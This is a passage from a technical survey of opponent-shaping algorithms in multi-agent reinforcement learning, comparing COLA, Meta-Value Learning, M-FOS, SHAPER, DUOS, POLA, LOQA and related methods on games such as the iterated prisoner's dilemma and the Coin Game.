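Whether the networks learn to satisfy the equations is a separate question from whether players who use them reach good outcomes. For the first question, the table compares COLA's consistency loss with that of the highest HOLA order that Willi and colleagues tabulated for each game. The games differ in scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

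| Game | Look-ahead rate α | Highest HOLA order tabulated | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.1 | 0.000002 (sixth) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tandem | 1 | 131,072 (sixth) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Matching pennies | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹² (fourth) | 0.000003 |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 6.56 (fourth) | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ (fourth) | 0.000004 |
| Ultimatum game | 1.1 | 0.01 (fourth) | 0.0004 |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 0.00000009 (fourth) | 0.16 |
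| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 381 (fourth) | 1.06 |

At the high rates, where the HOLA sequence diverges, COLA is far more consistent. At the low rates, HOLA is more consistent in every game except Tandem, because its error shrinks with each order while COLA's is limited by the precision of its networks. In matching pennies at α = 0.5, even first-order LOLA has a smaller consistency loss than COLA.

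The networks' precision depends on the game. The Tandem game has linear solutions, which a tiny network can represent almost exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma, each network has to learn a function of ten parameters, and the result is much less accurate. At α = 0.03, COLA's loss of 0.16 is about 80 times LOLA's, so COLA is less consistent than LOLA at that setting, even though it was designed for consistency. Willi and colleagues acknowledge that COLA's losses in this game are high and leave better solutions to future work.

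Where the HOLA sequence converges, COLA finds roughly the same updates. In the Tandem game, its cosine similarity to sixth-order HOLA is 1.00 at α = 0.01 and 0.99 at α = 0.1. It falls to 0.80 at α = 0.3, where the sequence converges slowly, and to 0.08 at α = 0.5, where it no longer converges.

### Tandem and matching pennies

In the Tandem game, COLA and eighth-order HOLA pairs reached similar outcomes that were not on the line of stable fixed points, as the theory predicts. At α = 1, LOLA, Stable Opponent Shaping and eighth-order HOLA diverged, while COLA and competitive gradient descent converged.

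But COLA settles at a point with high loss. If both networks learn the same linear rule, the average loss at α = 1 is 2, while competitive gradient descent brings it to 0. On this game, COLA's robustness is an improvement only over methods that fail completely, and a player who wanted a low loss would choose a method without shaping.

In one-shot matching pennies at α = 10, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at low values of α.

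They also tested whether consistency makes learning more stable. For HOLA of different orders and for COLA networks trained for 800 and 80,000 steps, they plotted the consistency loss against the variance of the players' losses during learning. More consistent rules tended to have lower variance. This suggests that consistency helps, but methods that diverge at α = 10 are bound to have high variance and high consistency loss, so the comparison cannot show whether inconsistency causes instability or is only a symptom of it.

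### The Ultimatum game

In this version of the Ultimatum game, player 1 divides $10 either fairly ($5 each) or unfairly ($8 for itself and $2 for player 2). Player 2 always accepts a fair split and can accept or reject an unfair one. If player 2 rejects the split, both get nothing. Player 1's only parameter is the log-odds of proposing the fair split, and player 2's is the log-odds of accepting the unfair one.

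Two naive learners usually end with the unfair split. Player 2 earns more by accepting $2 than by rejecting it, so it learns to accept. Once player 2 accepts with a probability above 5/8, player 1 earns more from the unfair offer. At a low look-ahead rate, every method that Willi and colleagues tried ended with the unfair split. At a high rate, only COLA reached the fair split consistently, while LOLA, Stable Opponent Shaping, competitive gradient descent and fourth-order HOLA did not.

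Shaping favours player 2 because a rejection costs player 1 $8 and player 2 only $2, which gives player 2 the stronger threat. Player 2 can make fair offers more attractive by rejecting unfair ones, and player 1 can make acceptance more attractive by offering nothing better. If we treat the two probabilities themselves as the parameters, player 2's shaping term pushes acceptance down with a strength of α(40 − 16p), where p is player 2's probability of accepting an unfair offer. This strength is at least 24α, while player 1's shaping term pushes fair offers down with a strength of at most 16α.

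The same terms appear in LOLA, so they do not explain why only COLA reached the fair split reliably. COLA's greater consistency is a plausible reason, but the differences are small. At α = 1.1, the consistency loss was 0.002 for LOLA and 0.0004 for COLA.

Willi and colleagues count this result among COLA's "prosocial" solutions. The players' total is $10 in both outcomes, so the fair split benefits player 2 at player 1's expense. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, leaves both players better off than mutual defection.

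### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

At α = 0.03, COLA pairs defected, as did all the others. At α = 1, COLA pairs cooperated most of the time and came close to the best possible total payoff, while HOLA diverged and competitive gradient descent led to defection.

Willi and colleagues write in their introduction that COLA, unlike LOLA, "does not find tit-for-tat", but in their results they describe the policy behind this cooperation as a noisier one that is qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat. In their slides they also call it similar to tit-for-tat. These descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the exact strategy and the others to its general shape. Either way, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping learn a cleaner tit-for-tat at the same rate.

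The prisoner's dilemma results therefore give no evidence that correct mutual models improve cooperation. They do show that cooperation survives when the players' models of each other improve, which Foerster and colleagues had left in some doubt because second-order LOLA earned slightly lower rewards in their test. But a consistency loss of 1.06 is small only compared with 381. These players were not consistent, and no one knows what policy an exact solution would produce in this game.

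### Existence, scale and later work

Willi and colleagues list the existence of solutions in general games as an open question. A simple calculation shows that one cannot take existence for granted. Let both players have the loss xy, the game in which the only Nash equilibrium is a saddle point. If f₁ is linear with coefficient a on x, the two equations together require

a(1 − 2α²) = 2α².

At α = 1/√2, about 0.707, the left side is zero and the right side is 1, so there is no linear solution. The same argument applies to the slopes at the origin of any pair of rules, so no pair with finite slopes there can satisfy the equations at this rate.

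A related theory has the same difficulty. Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, study players who each hold a conjecture about how the other's action depends on their own, and ask when both conjectures are correct. COLA also requires mutually correct beliefs about influence, but on learning steps rather than actions. An equilibrium with correct conjectures may not exist even if all costs are quadratic. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) adds that in some two-firm markets there may be no consistent conjectures of a simple polynomial form.

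If no exact solution exists, COLA's training still returns two networks, but the loss stays above zero. The loss can also stay above zero because the networks are too small or too briefly trained, so we cannot conclude from a positive loss alone that a game has no solution. Either cause might explain the loss of 1.06 in the prisoner's dilemma.

No one has shown that COLA works for more than two players or for large policies. The equations extend easily to more players, since each player's loss would include the steps of all the others, but Willi and colleagues neither prove nor test anything for that case. Large policies are the harder problem, because COLA's networks take both players' parameters as input and return a step for every parameter, and training has to sample the whole region where learning might go. Precision was already poor with ten parameters in total, and a small neural-network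 policy has thousands.

Later researchers have used COLA's theoretical results more than the method itself. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* cites Willi and colleagues for the finding that competitive gradient descent fails to find the best strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. It compares its own method with LOLA, Stable Opponent Shaping and competitive gradient descent, but not with COLA.

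Cooijmans and colleagues reimplemented COLA and compared it with other learners on a game from Letcher's thesis that has two stable fixed points, one of them better for both players. They tracked which starting points led to the better one. Naive learners went to the nearer fixed point, and LOLA reached the better one from only slightly more starting points. Second-order LOLA reached it from more still but was unstable around the saddle point between the two, and third-order LOLA did significantly worse. COLA improved on these both near the saddle point and towards the edges of the area they surveyed.

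As α grew, however, COLA overshot the better point. A COLA player forecasts a single step, so it can look further ahead only by raising α, which makes that step longer. The player then plans around one large move, although the other player will make many small ones and can change direction after each.

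## What if an agent shapes the whole course of learning instead of one step?

A player can assume many small learning steps and add up the losses along the way, whereas COLA plans around one large step. Several methods do this by treating learning as a game, called the meta-game. A move in the meta-game is a new policy or a change to the old one, and after each move the players receive the payoffs of their current policies against each other. To do well, a player needs a high total payoff over the other's whole course of learning, including the early period, when steering the other may lower its own payoff.

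### A value for every pair of parameters

In Meta-Value Learning, Cooijmans and colleagues give each pair of parameter lists a meta-value. This is the player's loss at that pair plus the discounted losses at all the points that learning will visit afterwards. They write it with rewards. With losses, player 1's meta-value is

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) = L₁(θ₁, θ₂) + βV₁(θ₁′, θ₂′)

θ₁′ = θ₁ − α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

θ₂′ = θ₂ − α∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

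The meta-discount β, between 0 and 1, applies between learning steps, whereas the discount of 0.96 in the prisoner's dilemma applies between rounds. At β = 0, both players are naive learners. At β = 0.9, a loss ten learning steps ahead counts about a third as much as a present one.

Unlike in LOLA, the θ₁′ and θ₂′ forecast inside the value are also the parameters the players move to. If both players follow the gradients of their own meta-values, each value correctly sums over what will actually happen, including the player's own later steps, which COLA's consistency equations leave out. The recursion runs forward in time, from each pair of parameters to the next, so neither player has to model an opponent of a lower order.

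As with COLA, nobody has a general formula for the solution, but we can solve the equation for the Tandem game, which Cooijmans and colleagues did not test. In practice they multiply L₁ by 1 − β, so that the gradients keep the same scale when β changes. With that version and α = 0.1, the pair comes to rest at

s = 1 + βk/(1 − β),

where s is x + y as before and k is the amount by which each player eases off per unit of total pedalling.

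| Meta-discount β | k | Resting s | Extra loss per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 1.136 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 0.064 | 1.572 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 3.125 | 6.641 |

At the same α, LOLA's extra loss is 0.410, so a player with a long view can be far more arrogant than LOLA. Suppose player 1 raises x by one unit. Both players then ease off equally until s is back at its resting value, which leaves x half a unit higher and y half a unit lower. Player 1 keeps that lead at every later step, while the cost of the extra pedalling soon fades. The more weight the players put on the distant future, the more the lead is worth to them, but since both push for it, neither gets it. (The equation also has a second solution for each positive β in the table, under which the pair overshoots its resting point by more at every step.)

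### Learning the value

Cooijmans and colleagues train a neural network to output V₁, a single number, for any pair of parameter lists. They start from random policies and let both players learn for a number of steps, with player 1 following the gradient of the network. At each step, the network's value should equal the current loss plus β times its value at the next step. Training reduces the squared difference between the two.

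This method needs no derivative through the other player's learning step. If a change in θ₁ makes player 2 learn something useful, later losses fall, and the network assigns a lower value to the changed θ₁. Player 2 can follow any learning rule during training, including naive learning or LOLA, so the method does not have to assume that both players use it. But it needs access to player 2's parameters and data from many complete courses of player 2's learning.

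The gradient step can also be interpreted as choosing, among possible moves, the change in θ₁ that maximizes a linear approximation of the long-run value minus a penalty for large changes. The approximation is good only if player 2 also moves in small steps. The method then resembles independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of its own moves. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that independent Q-learning converges in games of mixed interests, but report that their version usually converges.

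The first test used the game from Letcher's thesis that has two stable fixed points, where COLA had overshot the better one. Raising β enlarged the region from which the players reached the better point, and above 0.9 they reached it from every starting point surveyed. Both players prefer the same point in this game, so a long view helps them coordinate. In the Tandem game their preferences conflict, and a long view makes each player push harder for its own.

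In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two Meta-Value learners averaged −1.05 each, close to full cooperation. Against a naive learner, a Meta-Value learner averaged −0.55, while the naive learner averaged −2.00, the same as it would get from constant mutual defection. Against LOLA, the Meta-Value learner did slightly worse, averaging −1.15 to LOLA's −1.03. In matching pennies, it won 0.24 per round from naive learners and 0.30 from LOLA.

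The cooperation depends on details of the training. The network normally learns values for many meta-discounts at once. When Cooijmans and colleagues trained it only for 0.95, the meta-discount used in their tournament, the players ended in mutual defection. Other changes, such as removing the slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the training targets, also made cooperation less stable or the players easier to exploit. So a network trained on a correct equation for the value may still fail to produce cooperation. The method works only for small policies so far, because the network must take both players' parameters as input.

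### Model-Free Opponent Shaping

A player in the meta-game need not follow a gradient of its own. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, let it choose any policy at every step. Their method, M-FOS, trains a meta-policy, a neural network that plays the meta-game as follows:

- The state is the pair of policies that the players used in the last episode.
- The action is the policy that the M-FOS player will use in the next episode.
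- The reward is the M-FOS player's return in that episode.

After each episode, the other player updates its policy with its own learning algorithm. In the matrix games, a course of learning lasts 100 episodes, and M-FOS trains the meta-policy to maximise the total return over all of them.

M-FOS learns by trial and error how its policies affect the other player's learning. It varies its choices of policy, observes the total return over each course of learning, and makes the better choices more probable. As with the policy gradient in LOLA's estimator, it differentiates only the probabilities of its own choices. It treats the other learner as part of the environment, so that learner's algorithm can be a black box, even one that doesn't use gradients.

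M-FOS makes no assumption about how the other agent learns, but it must train against that agent, or a copy, through many complete courses of learning. In the matrix games, its input also includes the other agent's five probabilities of cooperating. In the Coin Game, where policies are neural networks, its input is limited to past play, though according to Lee and colleagues this includes both players' rewards.

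### What M-FOS earned

Lu and colleagues trained separate versions of the meta-policy with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks. Their main results give the better of the two for each opponent. The table lists the two separately and adds a later run by Cooijmans and colleagues, who used the published code. Each entry is M-FOS's average reward per step in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the opponent's in brackets. M-MAML is a learner that optimises its starting policy and then follows ordinary gradients.

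| Opponent | M-FOS with PPO | M-FOS with genetic algorithm | Later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 (−2.14) | −0.75 (−1.69) | −0.56 (−2.02) |
| LOLA | −1.03 (−1.02) | −0.73 (−2.09) | −1.02 (−1.02) |
| M-MAML | −0.84 (−1.52) | −0.67 (−1.86) | not reported |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | not reported | −1.01 |

M-FOS's result against naive learners is solid. LOLA had earned only −1.30 against the same opponent, despite having a perfect model of it. M-FOS first plays roughly tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then alternates between outright defection and a policy that still gives its opponent some reason to cooperate. The naive learner ends below −2, the score it could have guaranteed by always defecting, because its learning steps are too small to keep up with the changes in M-FOS's policy.

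To isolate this effect, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees the next policy in advance and computes a near-best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It did so by settling on extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating and accepting the smaller share the other player's best reply.

The claim that M-FOS exploits LOLA is much weaker because it rests only on results from the genetic algorithm. With PPO the two players cooperated, and they did so again in the later run. The genetic algorithm may have found a strategy that gradient training misses, which would fit Foerster and colleagues' suggestion that global search might expose a weakness in LOLA. But none of these papers reports reproducing the exploitation.

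Cooijmans and colleagues also question whether M-FOS learns in the usual sense. Its policy can change completely between episodes, while its opponents change theirs in small steps, so part of its advantage comes from changing faster.

In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 per round from naive learners and 0.19 from LOLA. The published scores against M-MAML in that game are unusable because the experiment trained M-MAML for one side of the game and then had it play the other.

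In Chicken, two players drive at each other, and each loses 100 if neither swerves. After a single update, LOLA committed to driving straight, so M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to give way and averaged −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. Two LOLA players crashed most of the time and averaged −85.96, whereas two M-FOS players averaged −0.01. With a learning rate 25 times smaller, Cooijmans and colleagues found an average of only −1.64 for two LOLA players, so the size of the loss depends on the step size.

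In the Coin Game, M-FOS scored 44.26 points against a PPO learner, which lost 24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each, and two M-FOS players scored 20.56 each. Some of M-FOS's advantage over PPO may not come from shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) found that an experienced agent can take every coin before a beginner reaches it, which stops the beginner from learning anything.

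### The regress one level up

Lu and colleagues say that two M-FOS players can train together without the infinite recursion that LOLA causes. This is right computationally, since neither player differentiates through the other. But each player improves its meta-policy while treating the other's as fixed, which makes it a naive learner in the meta-game. The difficulty from the prisoner's dilemma therefore returns, with whole learning strategies in place of policies.

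A player could respond by shaping how the other's meta-policy learns, but this would require a meta-meta-game in which each course of play is an entire M-FOS training run. According to Lee and colleagues' account of the published code, such a run in the prisoner's dilemma consists of 1,024 updates, each based on 4,096 courses of learning that last 100 episodes. A single course of play at the next level would therefore take about 419 million episodes. Two players at that level would again be naive about each other.

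Lu and colleagues stop at the first level and control where training starts. They introduce a probability λ that an M-FOS player meets a naive learner instead of another M-FOS player. Training begins with λ = 1, so each player first learns a good reply to naive learning. Then λ falls slowly to 0, until the M-FOS players face only each other. The idea comes from Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, a method for choosing among several equilibria. There, players start from a shared guess about how a rational opponent behaves and then adjust to each other until nothing changes.

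With this schedule, the M-FOS pairs learned something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. The naive learner at the bottom of the regress is now only the starting point of training, and by the end each player has adapted to its actual opponent. The result doesn't show that such training always ends in mutual cooperation, and a different starting guess might lead to another outcome.

Shapers that train only on naive learners do poorly against each other. Lee and colleagues had each method play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself, and scaled the scores so that 0 matched the worst tournament entrant and 1 the best. M-FOS scored 0.005 when trained on naive learners and 1.028 when trained with the λ schedule. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise notes that training on naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while joint training produces reciprocity.

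### One network with a long memory

For larger games, M-FOS needs two networks, one to play and one to control how the player changes between episodes. Khan and colleagues merge them in SHAPER, a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when the other player's course of learning ends. The memory holds both the moves within an episode, which a player needs for reciprocity, and traces of how the other player's behaviour has changed across episodes. SHAPER's weights stay fixed during a course of learning, and an evolutionary search then adjusts them to raise the total reward.

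SHAPER doesn't need the other agent's parameters or learning rule while it plays, but it trains only against naive learners. In a finite-length prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.1 and the naive learner averaged −2.8, so the naive learner was cooperating nearly all the time while SHAPER nearly always defected. In the same test, M-FOS averaged −0.6 and the naive learner −2.3.

Khan and colleagues tested the role of memory by having the other player stop learning after two episodes. SHAPER then switched to exploiting the fixed policy and averaged −0.8, while a version that cleared its memory between episodes averaged −1.25. In matching pennies with episodes of 100 rounds, clearing memory did not hurt performance, since one episode of that length reveals enough about the other player's current policy.

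Like LOLA, SHAPER stops anticipating at order 1. It models a naive learner correctly and far ahead, but it doesn't model another shaper. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 22.4 against a naive learner but 16.5 against a copy of itself, and 7.3 against M-FOS, which scored 5.1. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a tournament with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, where SHAPER averaged 1.35 and M-FOS averaged 1.42.

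*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes COALA-PG, a related method that applies the policy gradient to the other player's whole course of learning as if it were one long episode. Like a SHAPER agent, a COALA-PG agent chooses its actions based on its own record of play. When it trained with an M-FOS agent, the two cooperated and earned average payoffs of 0.850 and 0.853, on a different payoff scale.

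No one has published a match between COALA-PG and LOLA, because it would be unfair. COALA-PG would face a series of new LOLA learners and learn in detail how they adapt, while LOLA could not observe COALA-PG's updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* predicts that COALA-PG would extort LOLA as it does naive learners. On this view, the advantage goes to the agent whose training spans the other's learning, regardless of the other's order of anticipation.

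Lee and colleagues reimplemented COALA-PG because no code was available. Their version reproduced the published result against naive learners but not the one for training in a mixed population. Because of that mismatch, its last place in their prisoner's dilemma tournament is weak evidence about the original method.

### A learned update rule

LOLA is a hand-derived update rule. Whatever learning M-FOS and SHAPER do happens inside the network that plays the game. DUOS, by Lee and colleagues, trains a separate network to serve as the policy's update rule. The policy starts at random in every course of learning, so any skill it acquires comes from the rule.

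After each match in the matrix games, the rule takes several inputs. For each of the five situations a player can be in, it receives how often the situation came up, how often the other player cooperated in it, the agent's probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's payoff table and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It outputs a change in the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation. It never receives the other player's parameters, policy, payoffs or learning rule.

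Lee and colleagues train the rule to maximize the agent's return over 100 matches. They add random noise to the rule's changes, replay from the same start four times, and reinforce the changes that led to better results than the other three replays. As in M-FOS, they don't differentiate through the other player's learning. The training partners are naive learners (40%), copies of the agent (40%), and players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect (10% each).

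When the partner is a copy, training credits each player with the average of their two returns. Lee and colleagues justify this by symmetry, because two copies of one rule expect the same return in a symmetric game. But the averaging also makes training favor a rule that is good for both players to adopt at once. Two agents that improved their rules separately would not have this incentive, so DUOS's cooperation with copies of itself is partly due to the averaging.

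Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS averaged 3.96 points per round and the naive learner 0.90. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues tested whether this was shaping or just a strong final strategy by replaying the runs with DUOS using its final policy from the first match on. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation in the original runs came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time. This is the best evidence that a rule can shape a learner without access to its internals, although this naive learner computed its steps from DUOS's exact policy, which made its responses unusually regular.

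Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the whole course of learning and in 99.8% at the end. Agents whose rules came from separate training runs cooperated similarly. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It won overall because it lost narrowly and often reached outcomes that were good for both players.

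The same rule, without further training, came third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in Stag Hunt, a game where both players do best if they both make the riskier choice. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues used a different kind of rule that could only scale the steps of an ordinary policy gradient. The rule learned to leave those steps almost unchanged, so DUOS was in effect a naive learner in that game.

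DUOS handles other shapers with a finite version of the regress. Lee and colleagues freeze the rule, train an exploiter against it, add the exploiter to the training partners and resume training the rule. They do this six times. The exploiters see DUOS's current policy and choose their own policies after DUOS has updated, so the rule is trained against opponents that have more information than it does.

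In the prisoner's dilemma these rounds made almost no difference to the tournament score, which was 2.18 with them and 2.16 without. In matching pennies they helped, and DUOS no longer lost on average to any opponent in that game. But the chain stops while the final rule can still be exploited. A new exploiter trained against that rule gained 0.144 per round of matching pennies, down from 0.376 before the six rounds. An unexploitable player would have held it to zero.

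## How is opponent shaping done with neural networks?

Most of the results so far come from policies with five parameters, where a program can compute every derivative from a formula. M-FOS and SHAPER work with larger policies, but they require training over many complete runs of the other agent's learning. Using LOLA-style updates with neural networks presents three obstacles. The player must estimate second derivatives from noisy samples of play, and it usually can't see the other player's parameters. Its update also depends on which of many equivalent sets of parameters represents a policy, so two players with identical behaviour can learn different things.

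### Correct derivatives from samples

Machine-learning software can differentiate any objective that a programmer writes down. But average reward depends on the parameters through random choices of action, so programmers usually differentiate a substitute objective, the sampled reward times the log-probability of the actions, whose gradient is the policy gradient. The software treats the sampled reward as a fixed number, which leaves the first derivative correct but can drop terms from higher derivatives.

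*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) uses a coin example to show that applying the stand-in method twice can give the wrong second derivative. The coin lands heads with probability θ, and pays 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The average payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², whose second derivative is −4, but the method gives −2. If the rewards don't contain the parameters directly, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the method gets the second derivative right, but it still always gets the third wrong, and second-order LOLA needs the third.

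DiCE instead multiplies each reward by exp(τ − τ̄), where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions up to that reward, and τ̄ is the same number, which the software must treat as a constant when differentiating. The factor always equals 1, so it doesn't change the value of the objective. Its derivative is the factor times ∇τ, so each differentiation produces the correct log-probability term and leaves the factor in place for the next one. Foerster, Farquhar and their co-authors prove that the estimates are correct on average for derivatives of any order.

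LOLA-DiCE applies the DiCE gradient estimator to opponent shaping. Player 1 simulates a batch of episodes with the current policies and computes player 2's naive step from them, keeping track of how that step depends on θ₁. It then simulates a second batch in which player 2 uses its new parameters, and differentiates its own loss through both batches. This estimates the exact LOLA gradient instead of its Taylor approximation.

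An estimate that is correct on average can still be very noisy. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) reduces the noise with a critic, a network that learns to predict the future reward from each situation. It replaces the sampled rewards with advantages, where a move's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average in that situation. An inaccurate critic biases the estimate, so reducing the noise this way can make the estimate less accurate. DiCE could also supply the third derivatives that second-order LOLA needs, so noise is now a bigger obstacle to second-order LOLA than software.

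### Measuring change in behaviour

Suppose a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of cooperating, and the gradient of the loss is g. A gradient step with learning rate α changes the log-odds by −αg. If we store half the log-odds instead, the gradient with respect to the stored number is 2g, so the stored number changes by −2αg and the log-odds change by −4αg. The two versions of the policy behave the same before the step but differently after it. LOLA has this problem twice, in the player's own step and in the step it predicts for the opponent.

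With several parameters, the direction of the step can change too. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* describes a test in the iterated prisoner's dilemma in which each player still has five parameters. Twice the parameter for "I cooperated and you defected" is now also subtracted from the log-odds in the other four situations. The players can still represent every policy, but LOLA never finds tit-for-tat in this test.

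The paper's remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, minimizes a loss plus a penalty on large moves, much as competitive gradient descent does, but it penalizes the change in behaviour instead of the change in parameters. Write D(π, π̃) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of action probabilities differ, averaged over situations. Player 1 considers candidate policies π̃₁, and the update has two steps:

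- Inner step: for each candidate π̃₁, player 2's predicted reply π₂′ is the policy π̃₂ that minimizes L₂(π̃₁, π̃₂) + β_in D(π₂, π̃₂).
- Outer step: player 1 adopts the candidate that minimizes L₁(π̃₁, π₂′) + β_out D(π₁, π̃₁), taking into account that π₂′ depends on π̃₁.

The constants β_in and β_out set how far each player may move. The two problems depend only on policies, so parameter lists that give the same policy lead to equivalent updates, provided each minimum is unique. The same two steps give LOLA if they use linear approximations and penalize changes in parameters. Like LOLA, POLA assumes that player 2 replies to a policy that player 2 has not yet seen.

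These problems usually can't be solved exactly. For small games, an approximation called outer POLA replaces the inner problem with one gradient step and solves the outer problem with repeated steps. The table shows the players' learned probability of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs. The payoffs are the ones used throughout, up to a change of scale. In the column headings, the player's own last move comes first.

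| Method and form of the policy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, five log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed log-odds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, five log-odds | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
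| Outer POLA, mixed log-odds | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

LOLA learns perfect tit-for-tat in the original form but mostly defects with a neural network. In the mixed form, it cooperates only after the other player has exploited it. POLA reciprocates in all three forms, though less strictly with a neural network. After mutual cooperation, an opponent's defection lowers the network player's probability of cooperating from 0.99 to 0.45, a margin of 0.54. By the earlier estimate, cooperating becomes the better choice at a margin of about 0.52, so these players barely deter defection.

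For games with no formula for the players' expected returns, POLA-DiCE takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the inner and outer problems and estimates the gradients with DiCE. The researchers used 200 outer steps with 2 inner steps for each, and every step needs a new batch of 2,000 simulated episodes. A single update therefore uses 600 batches, or 1.2 million episodes, compared with two batches for LOLA-DiCE.

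They tested both methods with recurrent networks that remember the whole game, in 10 runs each. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA pairs sometimes reciprocated but often learned to defect. POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other, and defected against a player that always defects. In the corrected Coin Game, POLA pairs came close to the maximum of one third of a point per step, while LOLA pairs soon learned to take every coin. They also tried seven other inner learning rates for LOLA, and none gave better results, so a poorly chosen rate is a less likely explanation. Each Coin Game run took about a day on one graphics processor.

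Modelling the opponent with a neural network caused less trouble than using one for the player's own policy. When players kept their five log-odds but modelled the other player with a neural network, LOLA still learned tit-for-tat, except when the model had the mixed form. The researchers suggest that the predicted step is usually a move towards defection, whatever form the model takes, whereas the player's own step has to lead to reciprocity. POLA players that had to infer the other's policy from its moves did about as well in the prisoner's dilemma as those with direct access to it, and slightly worse in the Coin Game.

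### Replacing the learning step with action values

POLA still simulates the other player's learning and differentiates through it. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, dropped the learning step. Their method assumes that the other player's behaviour follows its action values. The action value Q₂(s, b) is the total discounted reward that player 2 can expect if it takes action b in situation s and then plays as usual. LOQA assumes that player 2 picks b with probability

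π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum runs over all its actions. Player 1 can influence this probability because player 2's future rewards depend on how player 1 responds.

If player 2 looks one round ahead in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 1.92d − 1 more to it than defecting, where d is again the margin by which player 1 reciprocates. The formula gives player 2 a 27% chance of cooperating with no reciprocity (d = 0) and about a 72% chance with full reciprocity (d = 1). Player 1 gains when player 2 cooperates, so player 1 has a reason to raise d.

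LOQA's update multiplies player 1's advantage at each moment by

∇₁ log π₁ + ∇₁ log π̂₂.

The first gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The second increases player 2's return from actions that were good for player 1, which makes player 2 more likely to take them. It needs only first derivatives and doesn't require player 2's parameters or learning rate, but it does require player 2's rewards, from which player 1 estimates player 2's action values. In the experiments, each player instead used the other's own action-value network, though Aghajohari and colleagues say an estimate could replace it.

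Each LOQA agent trained against copies of itself, including ones from earlier in training. In the Coin Game, two LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.30 per step, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against a player that always takes every coin, LOQA averaged −0.05 and POLA −0.03. LOQA took 2 hours to train, compared with 8 for POLA on the same kind of processor.

On larger grids, retaliating takes several steps, so random exploration seldom discovers it. All three LOQA runs passed a strict test of cooperation and resistance to exploitation on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of three passed at 7 by 7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed above 3 by 3. But Aghajohari and colleagues set the test's threshold high because LOQA scored far better on large grids, and they ran POLA and M-FOS with the settings published for those methods' original experiments. The result is therefore stronger evidence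 that LOQA learns quickly than that the other methods can't learn on large grids.

### Advantage Alignment

LOQA still has to differentiate the action-value estimate, and its formula becomes intractable when actions are continuous, such as the size of a bid. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, removed both difficulties. They drop the sum in the denominator of LOQA's formula, which leaves ∇₁ log π̂₂ ≈ β∇₁Q₂, where β is how strongly player 2's behaviour follows its action values. The policy gradient theorem turns ∇₁Q₂ into a sum over player 1's later actions, each weighted by player 2's advantage at that time. Collecting the terms for each action of player 1 gives an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

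A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

The sum runs over all earlier times k < t. Each part has a plain meaning:

- A¹ₜ is player 1's own advantage at time t, which an ordinary learner would use alone.
- The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for player 1 so far compared with its expectations. The discount γ gives recent events more weight.
- A²ₜ is player 2's advantage at time t, or how good the current moves are for player 2.
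- β sets the strength of the shaping. In practice the programmer chooses it.

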